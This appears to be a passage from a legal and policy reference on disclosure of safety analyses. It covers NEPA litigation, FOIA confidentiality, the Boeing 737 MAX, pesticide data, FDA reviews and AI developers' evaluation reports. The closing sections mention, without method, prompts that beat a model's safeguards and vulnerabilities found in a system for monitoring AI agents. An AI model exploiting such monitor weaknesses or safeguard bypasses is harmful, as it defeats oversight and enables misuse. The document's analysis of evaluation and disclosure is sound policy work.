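About 95% of those decisions were categorical exclusions, which have no detailed study to challenge. A director who has commissioned a full impact statement on a mine faces a much higher risk of a lawsuit. In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Bennon and Wilson (2023) followed 355 big projects that had completed such statements and found that more than a quarter drew lawsuits.

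| Group | Share that ended up in court |
| --- | --- |
| All NEPA decisions, 2001–2013 | about 0.2% |
| Final impact statements, 2001–2013 (court rulings on adequacy only) | 16% |
| Large energy and transport projects, 2010–2018 | 28% |
| Wind projects in that group | 38% |
| Pipelines in that group | 50% |
| Solar projects in that group | nearly two-thirds |

The chance of losing also depends on what one counts. Ruple and Race found that the government won 63% of cases and lost 19%, and the rest had neutral outcomes. But the wins include cases that judges dismissed on procedural grounds or plaintiffs dropped. Their yearly figures for 2005 to 2013 include 312 rulings on whether a final impact statement was adequate, and the agency lost 130 of them, or 42%. Those 130 losses equal only 7% of all the final statements published in those years.

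The official counts stop at 2013. Some of the main figures since then come from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to limit NEPA lawsuits. Its *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, and agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal. A follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, covers more than 1,400 cases and includes the district courts. In 26% of rulings, the judge found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. The median project spent one year and seven months in court. This is shorter than the 4.2 years partly because it is measured from the start of the lawsuit and many cases never reach an appeal.

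The Breakthrough Institute concludes that these lawsuits mostly cause delay. Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, disputes this in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025). He argues that win rates reveal little about the merits of the cases. Cases may settle without a published ruling, so the data miss many outcomes. The fear of a lawsuit may also have improved or worsened projects that never went to court.

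Solar power on public land gives some evidence of that effect. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* found lawsuits over 12 of 32 solar projects and 8 of 16 wind projects that had completed impact statements. Agencies and developers won most of the cases, but lawsuits helped end three renewable projects and significantly delayed six more. Many of the lawsuits concerned projects that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) had rushed through in 2010 and 2011. The researchers found no new lawsuits against BLM's reviews of renewable projects after January 2014.

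The researchers suggest that BLM and the developers may have learned to consult tribes and local groups and to avoid sensitive sites. That would fit Taylor's theory, since the threat of a lawsuit would have changed projects even though most of the lawsuits failed. But the researchers also suggest that the opponents gave up because they kept losing. The lack of lawsuits can't show which explanation is right.

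The legal threat is weaker when courts are slow, unless a judge halts work in the meantime. Four of the 12 solar projects were built and running before the appeals courts ruled. If the hypothetical mine follows that pattern, the springs could dry up, as the biologist predicted, before a court rules.

### The appeals of 2025

*Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that federal appeals courts issued 32 substantive NEPA decisions in 2025. Agencies won 22, lost 3 and partly won 6. The paper apparently leaves the remaining case out of its statistics because it had no majority ruling on NEPA. It puts the agencies' success rate at 71% counting only outright wins, or 81% counting each partial win as half a win. Its separate breakdown by agency implies 24 outright wins, so the true rate of outright wins is probably between 71% and 75%.

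Agencies did much better after *Seven County*, the Supreme Court's May 2025 ruling in favour of deference to agencies. They won 11 of the next 12 cases in the tally and partly won the other, compared with 11 wins in 19 cases earlier in the year. The energy regulator FERC won all eight of its cases, but four came before the ruling and four after, so they don't explain the difference. Twelve cases are too few to establish a new win rate.

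One of the earlier defeats is especially relevant to overruled analysis. The Ninth Circuit ruled against an Agriculture Department wildlife programme because the programme's environmental assessment hadn't properly engaged with contrary scientific views. Later courts may still accept that kind of argument, but an agency that answers its critics plausibly now has a better chance of winning.

Even a successful lawsuit may not stop the project. Judges had to decide on a remedy in three of the 2025 appeals, and they did not cancel the agency's action in any of them.

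### Defensive paperwork and delay

Managers seem to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously, though not always in the way Taylor's theory would suggest. In *Environmental and social risks*, Mortimer, Stern and colleagues (2011) surveyed Forest Service project leaders about why they had chosen a full impact statement over a shorter environmental assessment. According to a summary in The Smokey Wire's *NEPA for the 21st Century papers* (2020), 72% of the 106 who answered ranked public controversy among their top three reasons, 49% ranked the likelihood of litigation and appeals, and only 31% ranked likely environmental effects, which are the legal test.

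The extra work may not even help in court. Mortimer and colleagues found that in lawsuits from 1989 to 2006, the Forest Service defended full statements no more successfully than short assessments. The comparison is slightly biased against full statements, since the agency tends to write them for its most controversial projects, and a short assessment of the same project might have done worse.

Judges helped create the incentive to write long reviews. The Smokey Wire's *High litigation rates for energy projects* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Bennon and Wilson describe a game of "cat and mouse". Courts were far less deferential about topics an agency had left out, so opponents searched for omissions and agencies studied everything they could think of. This is bad for budgets and also for disclosure, because a reader can miss the one worrying paragraph about the springs in a thousand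 pages on noise, traffic and archaeology.

The median impact statement took 3.6 years between 2010 and 2017. The latest government study found a median of 2.8 years, according to *NEPA: Are New Developments Actually Speeding Federal Permit Reviews?*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields. Neither figure shows how much of that time agencies spent preparing for lawsuits, because a developer's change of plan or a shortage of funds can also delay a study. Ruple and Race warn that hurrying may backfire, since opponents sued the faster agencies more often. But they had data on only a few agencies, and the pattern could easily be due to chance.

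The Breakthrough Institute's main example of harmful delay is the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to reduce fire risk on about 7,000 acres of a California forest. An environmental group sued in 2013. In 2017 a judge found that the Forest Service hadn't looked hard enough at the effects on the northern spotted owl, and blocked the work until the agency supplied more analysis. The judge lifted the order in March 2018, and the Forest Service won the appeal in June 2019. In 2020, before substantial work had begun, a huge wildfire burned the whole area.

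The Institute goes too far when it asserts that the lawsuit probably did the owl more harm than the thinning could have. It concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. The judge had also found a real flaw, and the Forest Service had more than two years between the end of the order and the fire. Still, the case shows that delaying a project meant to prevent harm can be dangerous.

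### Does fear of release keep warnings off paper?

The deliberative process privilege rests on the prediction that exposure would make officials less candid. AI companies similarly fear that others will use their test results against them. The prediction about candor is hard to check because researchers cannot count warnings that nobody wrote down.

One piece of direct evidence is an anecdote from a commenter on The Smokey Wire who had worked on the Forest Service's environmental reviews. The commenter recalled that the agency's lawyers "did not want to write things down", and that even a training document on when NEPA applies took months or years to get out. The commenter guessed that the lawyers feared leaks that would help opponents in court.

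This is a single recollection, and it concerns lawyers and legal guidance. The same commenter said specialists in forestry, fish or wildlife would have written such guidance without hesitation. If anything, the story suggests that fear of exposure affects some professions much more than others.

The Westway case is firmer evidence of a related problem. The project's consultants recorded the new fish data despite fear of FOIA, but that fear kept the data from the Army Corps engineer who was reviewing the permit. This kind of chilling effect could do more harm than a few missing emails, and a study that only counted documents would not detect it.

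Many analysts have written frankly despite the possibility of release. Hanauer criticised an accepted reactor design in 1972, when FOIA was already in force, and BLM's specialists predicted long-term harm to wildlife in 2003. But these documents don't show how many other people stayed quiet, and some of the analysts may have written freely because they expected the privilege to protect them. Publishing all internal advice could therefore discourage frank writing more than the present rules do.

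The effect probably also depends on whether the law requires the analysis. An official can keep a warning out of FOIA's reach by not writing it down, but under NEPA omitting it is also risky, because a court may fault an impact statement that leaves out an important effect. Consistent with this, managers in the Forest Service survey responded to the threat of litigation with longer studies.

The fear of losing candour is a better reason to protect an official's informal advice than to withhold a technical analysis that the agency had to produce anyway. But a specialist who expects the analysis to be published can still soften its conclusions. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar analyses from before and after a change in the disclosure rules, and ask the specialists what they left out.

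## Can the public see a company's safety data once a regulator holds it?

The public usually can't see a company's safety data once a regulator holds it, unless lawmakers have written a special rule for that industry. FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a company's confidential business information, and since 2019 the agency has mainly had to show that the company keeps the information private. Pesticide, chemical and drug laws treat safety data differently.

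### How "confidential" lost its harm test

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers a company's commercial or financial information only if it came from someone outside the government and is "privileged or confidential". The statute doesn't define "confidential", so the courts had to define it.

*National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974) concerned a request for financial records that companies with concessions in national parks had to give the Park Service. The D.C. Circuit held that a company's habit of keeping such records private wasn't enough to justify withholding them. Release also had to be likely either to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or to cause the company "substantial harm" in competition. In 1983 the same court added that this meant harm from rivals using the information, not from bad publicity.

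Safety data had a decent chance of being disclosed under that test. In a 1990 case, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to withhold animal tests and complaint surveys on silicone breast implants. The manufacturer had supplied them voluntarily, but the judge found neither kind of harm, partly because the FDA could have compelled the manufacturer to hand them over.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) made it much easier for agencies to withhold information that companies submit voluntarily. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It analysed failures and mistakes at the plants, partly by asking workers for candid comments. It sent its reports to its members and to the NRC, on condition that the NRC not pass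 them on without INPO's consent. Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear group, requested the reports in 1984, and the NRC refused.

The judges held, by seven votes to four, that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't customarily release it to the public. They reasoned that companies would stop cooperating if the government released what they had shared in confidence. The NRC had conceded that it could force its licensees to produce the same information, but the majority thought this made no difference.

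Critical Mass warned that agencies and industries could now agree to keep information from the public. It alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered its voluntary system. The majority replied that FOIA doesn't require an agency to regulate in whatever way produces the most public information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that companies could make a category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom. She also thought the reports would have shown how well the NRC was doing its job.

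The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual grocery stores took in from food stamps. Six justices held that commercial information is confidential "at least" where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). They did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

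Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, thought the old test too strict but would have kept a requirement of "genuine harm" to the owner's business, which embarrassment would not have met. This matters a great deal for safety findings, because a failed test may embarrass a company without revealing anything useful to its rivals.

Requesters' one remaining argument is that FOIA's foreseeable-harm requirement, added in 2016, lets an agency withhold the data only if it foresees that release would harm the company's business. At least one trial judge in Washington has read the requirement that way. But it doesn't apply where another law forbids release, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose much of this information without authorization. It is therefore unsettled how much the 2016 change helps requesters.

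### What the nuclear industry knew and the public didn't

The INPO arrangement reduced what the NRC published. The agency issued about 90 public safety notices a year, but over two years it decided not to issue about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly set relief valves, which had caused trouble at three plants. INPO sent its own report to plant operators before the notice was finished, so the staff dropped it and people living near the plants did not get the warning.

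The loss was limited, because operators still had to report individual incidents to the NRC, and those reports were public. But the public did not see the NRC's judgement that a fault might also affect other plants. The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the same subject.

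In 1993 Critical Mass obtained another kind of INPO report, confidential evaluations of nuclear plants, but would not say how it got them. It compared 56 evaluations with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants and found gaps in all eight areas INPO had evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the NRC had addressed 13 of the 35 problems INPO had listed with operator training and qualification. The newspaper could not confirm that the evaluations were authentic.

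An NRC spokesman replied that INPO's list was longer because its inspections went beyond the safety matters the NRC regulates. That may explain much of the gap, but a poorly trained operator is a safety matter, and outsiders could not ask about the other 22 problems until someone leaked the evaluations.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that most of the causes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly after a single false sensor reading. Boeing had misled the FAA about when the software could activate. The FAA grounded the plane in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software, the manuals and the proposed pilot training.

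FlyersRights, a passengers' group, requested the papers behind that review. The first search found 49,000 pages, so the group narrowed its request to records the FAA would rely on in deciding whether the plane could fly again. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. et al. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021) lists what the FAA did with them:

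| What the FAA did | Documents |
| --- | --- |
| Released in full | 5 |
| Removed only the names of junior Boeing staff | 22 |
| Redacted under Exemption 4, sometimes with names too | 38 |
| Withheld in full | 37 |

(These add up to 102, although the FAA's index had 108 entries.) The missing material included flight-test plans, safety analyses and Boeing's "means of compliance", the methods it used to show that the new design met the rules.

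Six aviation experts told the court that they couldn't assess the plane's safety without these documents. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly appreciated the wish for an independent analysis but held that the documents' importance to outside scrutiny "has no bearing" on whether FOIA requires their release. The ruling is harsh but probably correct, because Exemption 4 has no exception for information the public badly needs.

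FlyersRights accepted on appeal that Boeing customarily kept the information private, but argued that the company could no longer expect secrecy because the FAA's head had promised transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The D.C. Circuit held in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) that these general promises were not a commitment to release particular documents. A standing FAA order also told staff not to release an applicant's proprietary data without written permission.

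Four of the documents contained the FAA's own comments, which FlyersRights argued were not "obtained from" Boeing. The court let the FAA redact two and withhold the other two entirely, 79 pages in all, because the comments would reveal Boeing's technical data. If an FAA engineer had objected to Boeing's safety case and been overruled, the objection might well appear in comments like these. Exemption 4 can therefore conceal a government specialist's warning as well as a company's. It also lacks the 25-year limit that applies to the deliberative process privilege.

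Outsiders could still read the FAA's published account of its review, which gave its conclusions and some of its reasons, but they couldn't check either against the test plans and analyses. Gregory Travis, one of the group's experts, complained in Fierce Electronics' *How Boeing secrets in two deadly 737 MAX crashes are shielding FAA* that "we don't even know" what a pilot should do if a warning light shows that MCAS has stopped working. The FAA and many pilots consider the plane safe, and nothing in the case suggests that the withheld papers prove otherwise.

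The D.C. Circuit expects agencies to release any part of their own comments that doesn't expose a company's information, and the FAA had rejected some of Boeing's objections to disclosure. Paul Hudson, the group's president, therefore overstated the ruling's effect when he said it lets every agency hide the details of its decisions. The ruling is still very bad for anyone who wants to repeat a regulator's analysis, since that requires the underlying data.

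### Pesticides and chemicals: Congress chose disclosure

Early pesticide law also kept safety data from the public, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1982). A 1972 amendment called for disclosing health and safety studies but left open whether a company could claim an entire study as a trade secret. The EPA thought it could not, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018). Congress settled the question in 1978 in section 10(d) of the pesticide statute, FIFRA. Under that section of the U.S. Code, the methods and results of tests on a registered pesticide, including data on harm to people and wildlife, "shall be available for disclosure to the public", though manufacturing processes can stay secret.

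The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) has a similar exception for industrial chemicals. Section 14(b) removes confidentiality from "any health and safety study" that a company submits on a chemical that is already on sale or subject to the Act's testing or notification rules. The EPA may not use Exemption 4 to refuse a FOIA request for such a study. The company can still keep its manufacturing processes and the proportions of its mixtures secret.

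A company that wants to keep anything else it submits secret must state a reasonable basis for expecting substantial competitive harm from disclosure, so chemicals law still uses the idea behind *National Parks*. The EPA must release even confidential information if it decides that people or the environment need protection from an unreasonable risk.

The exception only works if the EPA applies it. The Environmental Defense Fund's *The Trump EPA’s latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal* complained that the EPA accepted a confidentiality claim for studies behind one of its risk evaluations. The agency linked to company-written summaries of most of the studies but provided no summary of four. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, by contrast, argued that the EPA misreads section 14 when it routinely publishes full reports that cost companies millions of dollars. The Environmental Defense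 Fund has the stronger textual argument, at least when someone files a request, because the ban on using Exemption 4 is explicit.

Companies also argued that publishing their data took their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that a pesticide maker's health and safety data could be property, because state law protected them as trade secrets. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes property. But whether disclosure counted as a taking depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

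- Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised no secrecy, so disclosure took nothing.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law promised to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- From October 1978, the company knew that the EPA could disclose the data and submitted them anyway to get a registration. Disclosure took nothing.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure. Congress can therefore make safety data public at little constitutional risk if it announces the rule before companies submit the data. Disclosing data that companies have already submitted is riskier if the government promised to keep it confidential.

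### Glyphosate in the European Union

Monsanto also developed glyphosate, a weedkiller whose safety studies were the subject of two EU rulings on 7 March 2019. The European Food Safety Authority had concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed it as "probably carcinogenic". Four members of the European Parliament asked the Authority for unpublished cancer studies, and Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner on toxic chemicals, asked for two key toxicity studies. The Authority refused to release the parts they wanted, mainly to protect the companies' commercial interests.

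The EU's General Court annulled both of the European Food Safety Authority's refusals to release glyphosate studies, in *Hautala v. EFSA* and *Tweedale v. EFSA*. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that "relates to emissions into the environment". The Authority argued that the studies concerned glyphosate's dangers, not its emissions. The court held that glyphosate is certain to be released because people spray it on fields, and that the public is entitled to know the effects of an emission as well as its size.

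This reasoning depended on the kind of information the studies contained. Boeing's papers were withheld because they had been kept private, but privacy didn't prevent the studies' release. Requesters still had to sue and wait, and the judgment in Tweedale's case came more than four years after he brought it. A 2019 EU regulation, which has applied since March 2021, requires the Authority to publish such studies without a request, apart from details it accepts as confidential.

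### Drug reviews that include the dissent

Pesticide and chemicals laws make studies public, but not disagreements about them among the regulator's staff. In contrast, a 2007 American drug statute requires the FDA to post its review file for an approved drug on its website, within 30 days if the active ingredient is new. The file must include a summary of disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Managers may not alter a reviewer's scientific review once it is final. The FDA still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the file.

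Few American laws come as close as this one to exposing an overruled analysis in full. The approval of eteplirsen is an example. Sarepta Therapeutics developed the drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease caused by a lack of the protein dystrophin. In 12 patients, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks. The FDA's reviewers thought this increase was too small to predict a benefit. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, disagreed and decided to approve the drug.

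Ellis Unger, a senior official who oversaw the review, appealed, warning that the FDA would be approving "a scientifically elegant placebo" and giving families false hope. Woodcock argued that even a small increase was reasonably likely to help and that the agency should be flexible with a rare, deadly disease. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner, deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016, on condition that Sarepta run another trial.

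Anyone could then read the data, Unger's objections, Woodcock's answer and Califf's reasons. Publication came too late to affect the approval, but doctors still had to decide whether to prescribe the drug, and insurers whether to cover it. The following month, Anthem, a large insurer, refused to cover it. Anthem might have refused even without the publication, since the drug's label stated that a clinical benefit had not been established.

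The 2007 statute requires the FDA to publish such a dispute only when it approves the drug. If Woodcock had sided with the reviewers against approval, the agency would not have had to publish theirs. In 2025 the FDA began publishing letters declining to approve drugs, but those letters need not show how its staff disagreed.

### A failed AI safety test in a government file

Suppose the AI company from the start of this reference voluntarily gives its evaluator's report to a federal testing office. The report records the 9 successes in 40 attempts and recommends a delay. The office has no power to demand such reports and has promised to keep this one private. A journalist requests the report under FOIA, and no special disclosure law applies.

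The office would probably win under *Argus Leader*. The report is commercial information because it concerns a product the company sells. It came from outside the government, the company keeps such reports private, and the office gave an assurance of confidentiality. The journalist could argue that the office should release at least the sentence stating that the model failed. But a judge may presume that the office has already released everything it can separate from the confidential material.

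The older legal tests wouldn't help the journalist much. *Critical Mass* protects voluntary submissions of this kind. Under *National Parks*, the journalist could argue that releasing the result would embarrass the company without helping its rivals. But the office could answer that developers would stop sharing their test results and that, unlike the FDA with the implant studies, it could not compel them to continue.

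The answer would change for some parts of the report if Congress enacted a TSCA-style exception requiring disclosure of any "safety study" of a model on sale. The table is based on that assumption.

| Part of the report | *Argus Leader* | TSCA-style exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 9 successes in 40 attempts | Probably secret | Public |
| How the evaluator ran the test | Probably secret | Mostly public |
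| How the company trained the safeguards | Secret | Probably secret, like a manufacturing process |
| The prompts that beat the safeguards | Probably secret | Public, unless Congress adds a security exception |
| The advice to delay the release | Probably secret | Unclear |

Publishing prompts that get round a model's safeguards could be dangerous immediately. Chemicals law rarely faces this problem, because toxicity studies seldom help a reader poison anyone. It is unclear whether an evaluator's advice to delay a release would be disclosed, since a "study" might include the evaluator's findings but not a recommendation to management. An FDA-style rule would cover disagreements more clearly, but it exposes those among the regulator's staff rather than the company's. It would also need a regulator that reviews models before release.

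The exception would also be weaker if it covered only models on sale, because the journalist would get the result after the release that the evaluator wanted to delay. Congress could also cover models awaiting release, as TSCA does for some new chemicals.

The bigger difficulty is that the company volunteered the report. Pesticide makers keep submitting studies, even though the public can read them, because they can't sell their products otherwise. A developer that gains nothing comparable could stop sending reports. If the office announced in advance that it would publish failures, the notice might defeat Exemption 4 without a new statute, because the FAA accepted in the Boeing case that a company can't claim confidentiality for papers it submits knowing that the government will publish them. But the notice would also give the company a good reason to keep the report to itself.

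For the exception to work, Congress would probably have to require developers to submit their test results. It would also have to decide what to do about reports developers had already shared under a promise of secrecy, because under *Monsanto* the government might have to compensate them for publishing those reports.

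## What keeps an AI developer's internal risk assessments secret?

An AI developer can usually keep an internal risk assessment secret by not publishing it, because no general law gives outsiders a right to see it. Trade-secret law, contracts and lawyer-client privilege matter mainly when someone tries to obtain or disclose the assessment.

Releasing a model is not agency action, so the imaginary AI company doesn't have to circulate a draft study, answer the evaluator's objection or compile a record for a judge, and it can ignore a letter asking for the test results. It can also decide how long to keep the evaluator's report, unless a law requires otherwise or the company has reason to expect a lawsuit.

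A few outsiders can seek access to these assessments. Someone who sues the company over an injury can demand relevant documents, though a judge can order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential. Shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware can inspect some of its records if they have a proper purpose, but a 2025 amendment mostly limited them to formal papers such as board minutes. Those papers may not include the evaluator's report if it never reached the board.

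### Which test results are trade secrets?

A developer that restricts access to its reports can easily show that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Under the definition of a trade secret, it is harder to establish what a rival would gain from the information and whether outsiders could discover it themselves.

| Item | Strength of the claim |
| --- | --- |
| A test method | Strong, if the company designed it and hasn't published it |
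| A dangerous-capability score | Fair before release, weaker afterwards |
| A finding that a safeguard failed | Strong for the technical details, weak for the bare fact |
| A memo advising delay | Weak, apart from technical details and launch plans |

The test method is the easiest part of an assessment to claim as a trade secret, because a rival that obtained the evaluator's prompts and scoring rules could save months of work. The claim fails if the evaluator used a public benchmark or the company described the method in its system card.

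A score is less useful to a rival, who can't learn how to build the model from a result like "9 in 40". Before release, though, it might reveal how far the company has got. After release, outsiders can run their own tests, and trade-secret law treats independent discovery and reverse engineering as proper means of learning a secret. But outsiders may be unable to reproduce the score if the company tested a version without the usual safeguards.

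Details of a failed safeguard can be valuable because they save a rival from trying the same thing. But if the public learns only that the safeguard failed, the company may well lose customers because of how they react, not because of anything a rival could do with the information. The company could argue that rivals would use the failure in their advertising. That argument seems weak, though the statute doesn't define "economic value" and a judge might accept it.

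Of the four, the memo has the weakest claim to trade secrecy. A competitor would benefit from knowing that a launch might be delayed, but only until the launch happens. After that, the only thing left to keep secret is the embarrassing fact that a specialist advised against it.

Even a weak trade secret claim deters employees from leaking an internal risk assessment, because they can't be sure how a court would rule and would have to pay a lawyer to find out. If the company lost its claim, it still wouldn't have to publish anything.

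### Contracts and a narrow immunity

A confidentiality agreement can cover everything an employee learns at work that isn't public, so the company could sue over the memo's disclosure even if the memo is not a trade secret. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against people who report wrongdoing, and whistleblower laws override some of them.

Outside evaluators accept similar duties. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has a policy of sorting what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR (METR, 2026). The policy covers METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as technical information.

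The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people who disclose trade secrets a narrow immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It covers disclosure in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal.

The evaluator could therefore take the report to a California official, but not to a journalist or to METR. The wording doesn't cover officials of foreign bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, either. The requirement of a suspected violation is a bigger obstacle, because releasing a model against an evaluator's advice may be legal. The evaluator would be safer if the company had told customers that the safeguards worked, since that might be fraud. The immunity also does little to inform the public directly,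 because the official receives the secret in confidence.

### What lawyers can keep confidential

Companies can claim lawyer-client privilege, though they have no equivalent of the deliberative process privilege. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation so the lawyers can give legal advice. It protects the communication but not the facts in it.

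Whether attorney-client privilege protects a review depends on why the company carried it out. The D.C. Circuit asks whether getting legal advice was one of the significant purposes, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether it was the primary purpose. If the evaluator ran the test as a normal step before release, the report is probably an ordinary business document, and sending a copy to a lawyer doesn't change that. If the company's chief lawyer ordered a review of its legal exposure after the test, the resulting memo is probably privileged. An injured person who sued could still question the evaluator under oath about how many of the 40 attempts succeeded.

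Privilege also gives a company a reason to keep documents from its own outside evaluators, because showing privileged advice to an outsider can forfeit the protection. This concern is fair, but a company could exploit it by sending its most worrying reviews through its lawyers, then citing the risk of forfeiting privilege to withhold them.

### Who decides what an outside evaluator publishes?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

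The companies worried most that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. Another person, familiar with earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information the company considers crucial intellectual property. This leads to arguments and redactions.

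*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators until they know its models. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators are allowed to say when it has made large cuts.

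Anthropic's reply isn't consistent with all of its contracts. A week later METR, which had worked with Anthropic for months, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR expected different terms in future.

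The newer terms are better for readers. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications but kept the right to redact narrow categories of information, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

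The terms of four arrangements from 2026 show how much they vary:

| Arrangement | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Withdraw silently before approving the use of its information; redact or anonymise non-public information | METR noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
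| Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had made no redactions |
| Terms Anthropic announced in October | Redact narrow categories | Whether it thought the redactions justified |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it |

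The pilot produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which is unusually frank about the pressure on an evaluator. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and this influenced the pilot's terms and METR's later choices. METR was slow to contest redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant to its main assessment. None of the companies had a right to approve the report, but readers can't tell how many small omissions like this METR made.

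Unfavourable conclusions do get published. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, attribute the variation to one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can use these contracts to influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summarised or redacted version.

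In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out four options for what the public could be given about an assessment inside a company: no information, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, with the evidence behind the findings. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

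Under those terms, an outside evaluator who found the 9 successes in 40 could publish the figure. The company's own evaluator would gain less, because Charnock and colleagues don't ask for a list of staff whom managers overruled. But an outside evaluator with access to staff and documents could find the memo and report that someone had advised delay.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Developers also have a legal reason for secrecy, because test results can become evidence against the company that produced them.

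**Misuse of technical detail.** A report that explains how an evaluator got a model to help make a pathogen could let a reader do the same. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with deep access can learn how to get past a model's safeguards, and that this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked.

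Redaction solves most of this problem. The company can remove the prompts and the biology and still publish the 9 in 40 figure. Attackers can learn from that figure alone that an attempt may be worthwhile, so the company might reasonably delay publication until it has fixed the safeguard. Delay doesn't help if the company can't fix the safeguard, or if people have already downloaded copies of the model that it can't recall.

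**Exposed weaknesses.** Some findings reveal weaknesses in a company's defences against intruders or its own AI agents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Publishing them before Anthropic could fix them would have been reckless.

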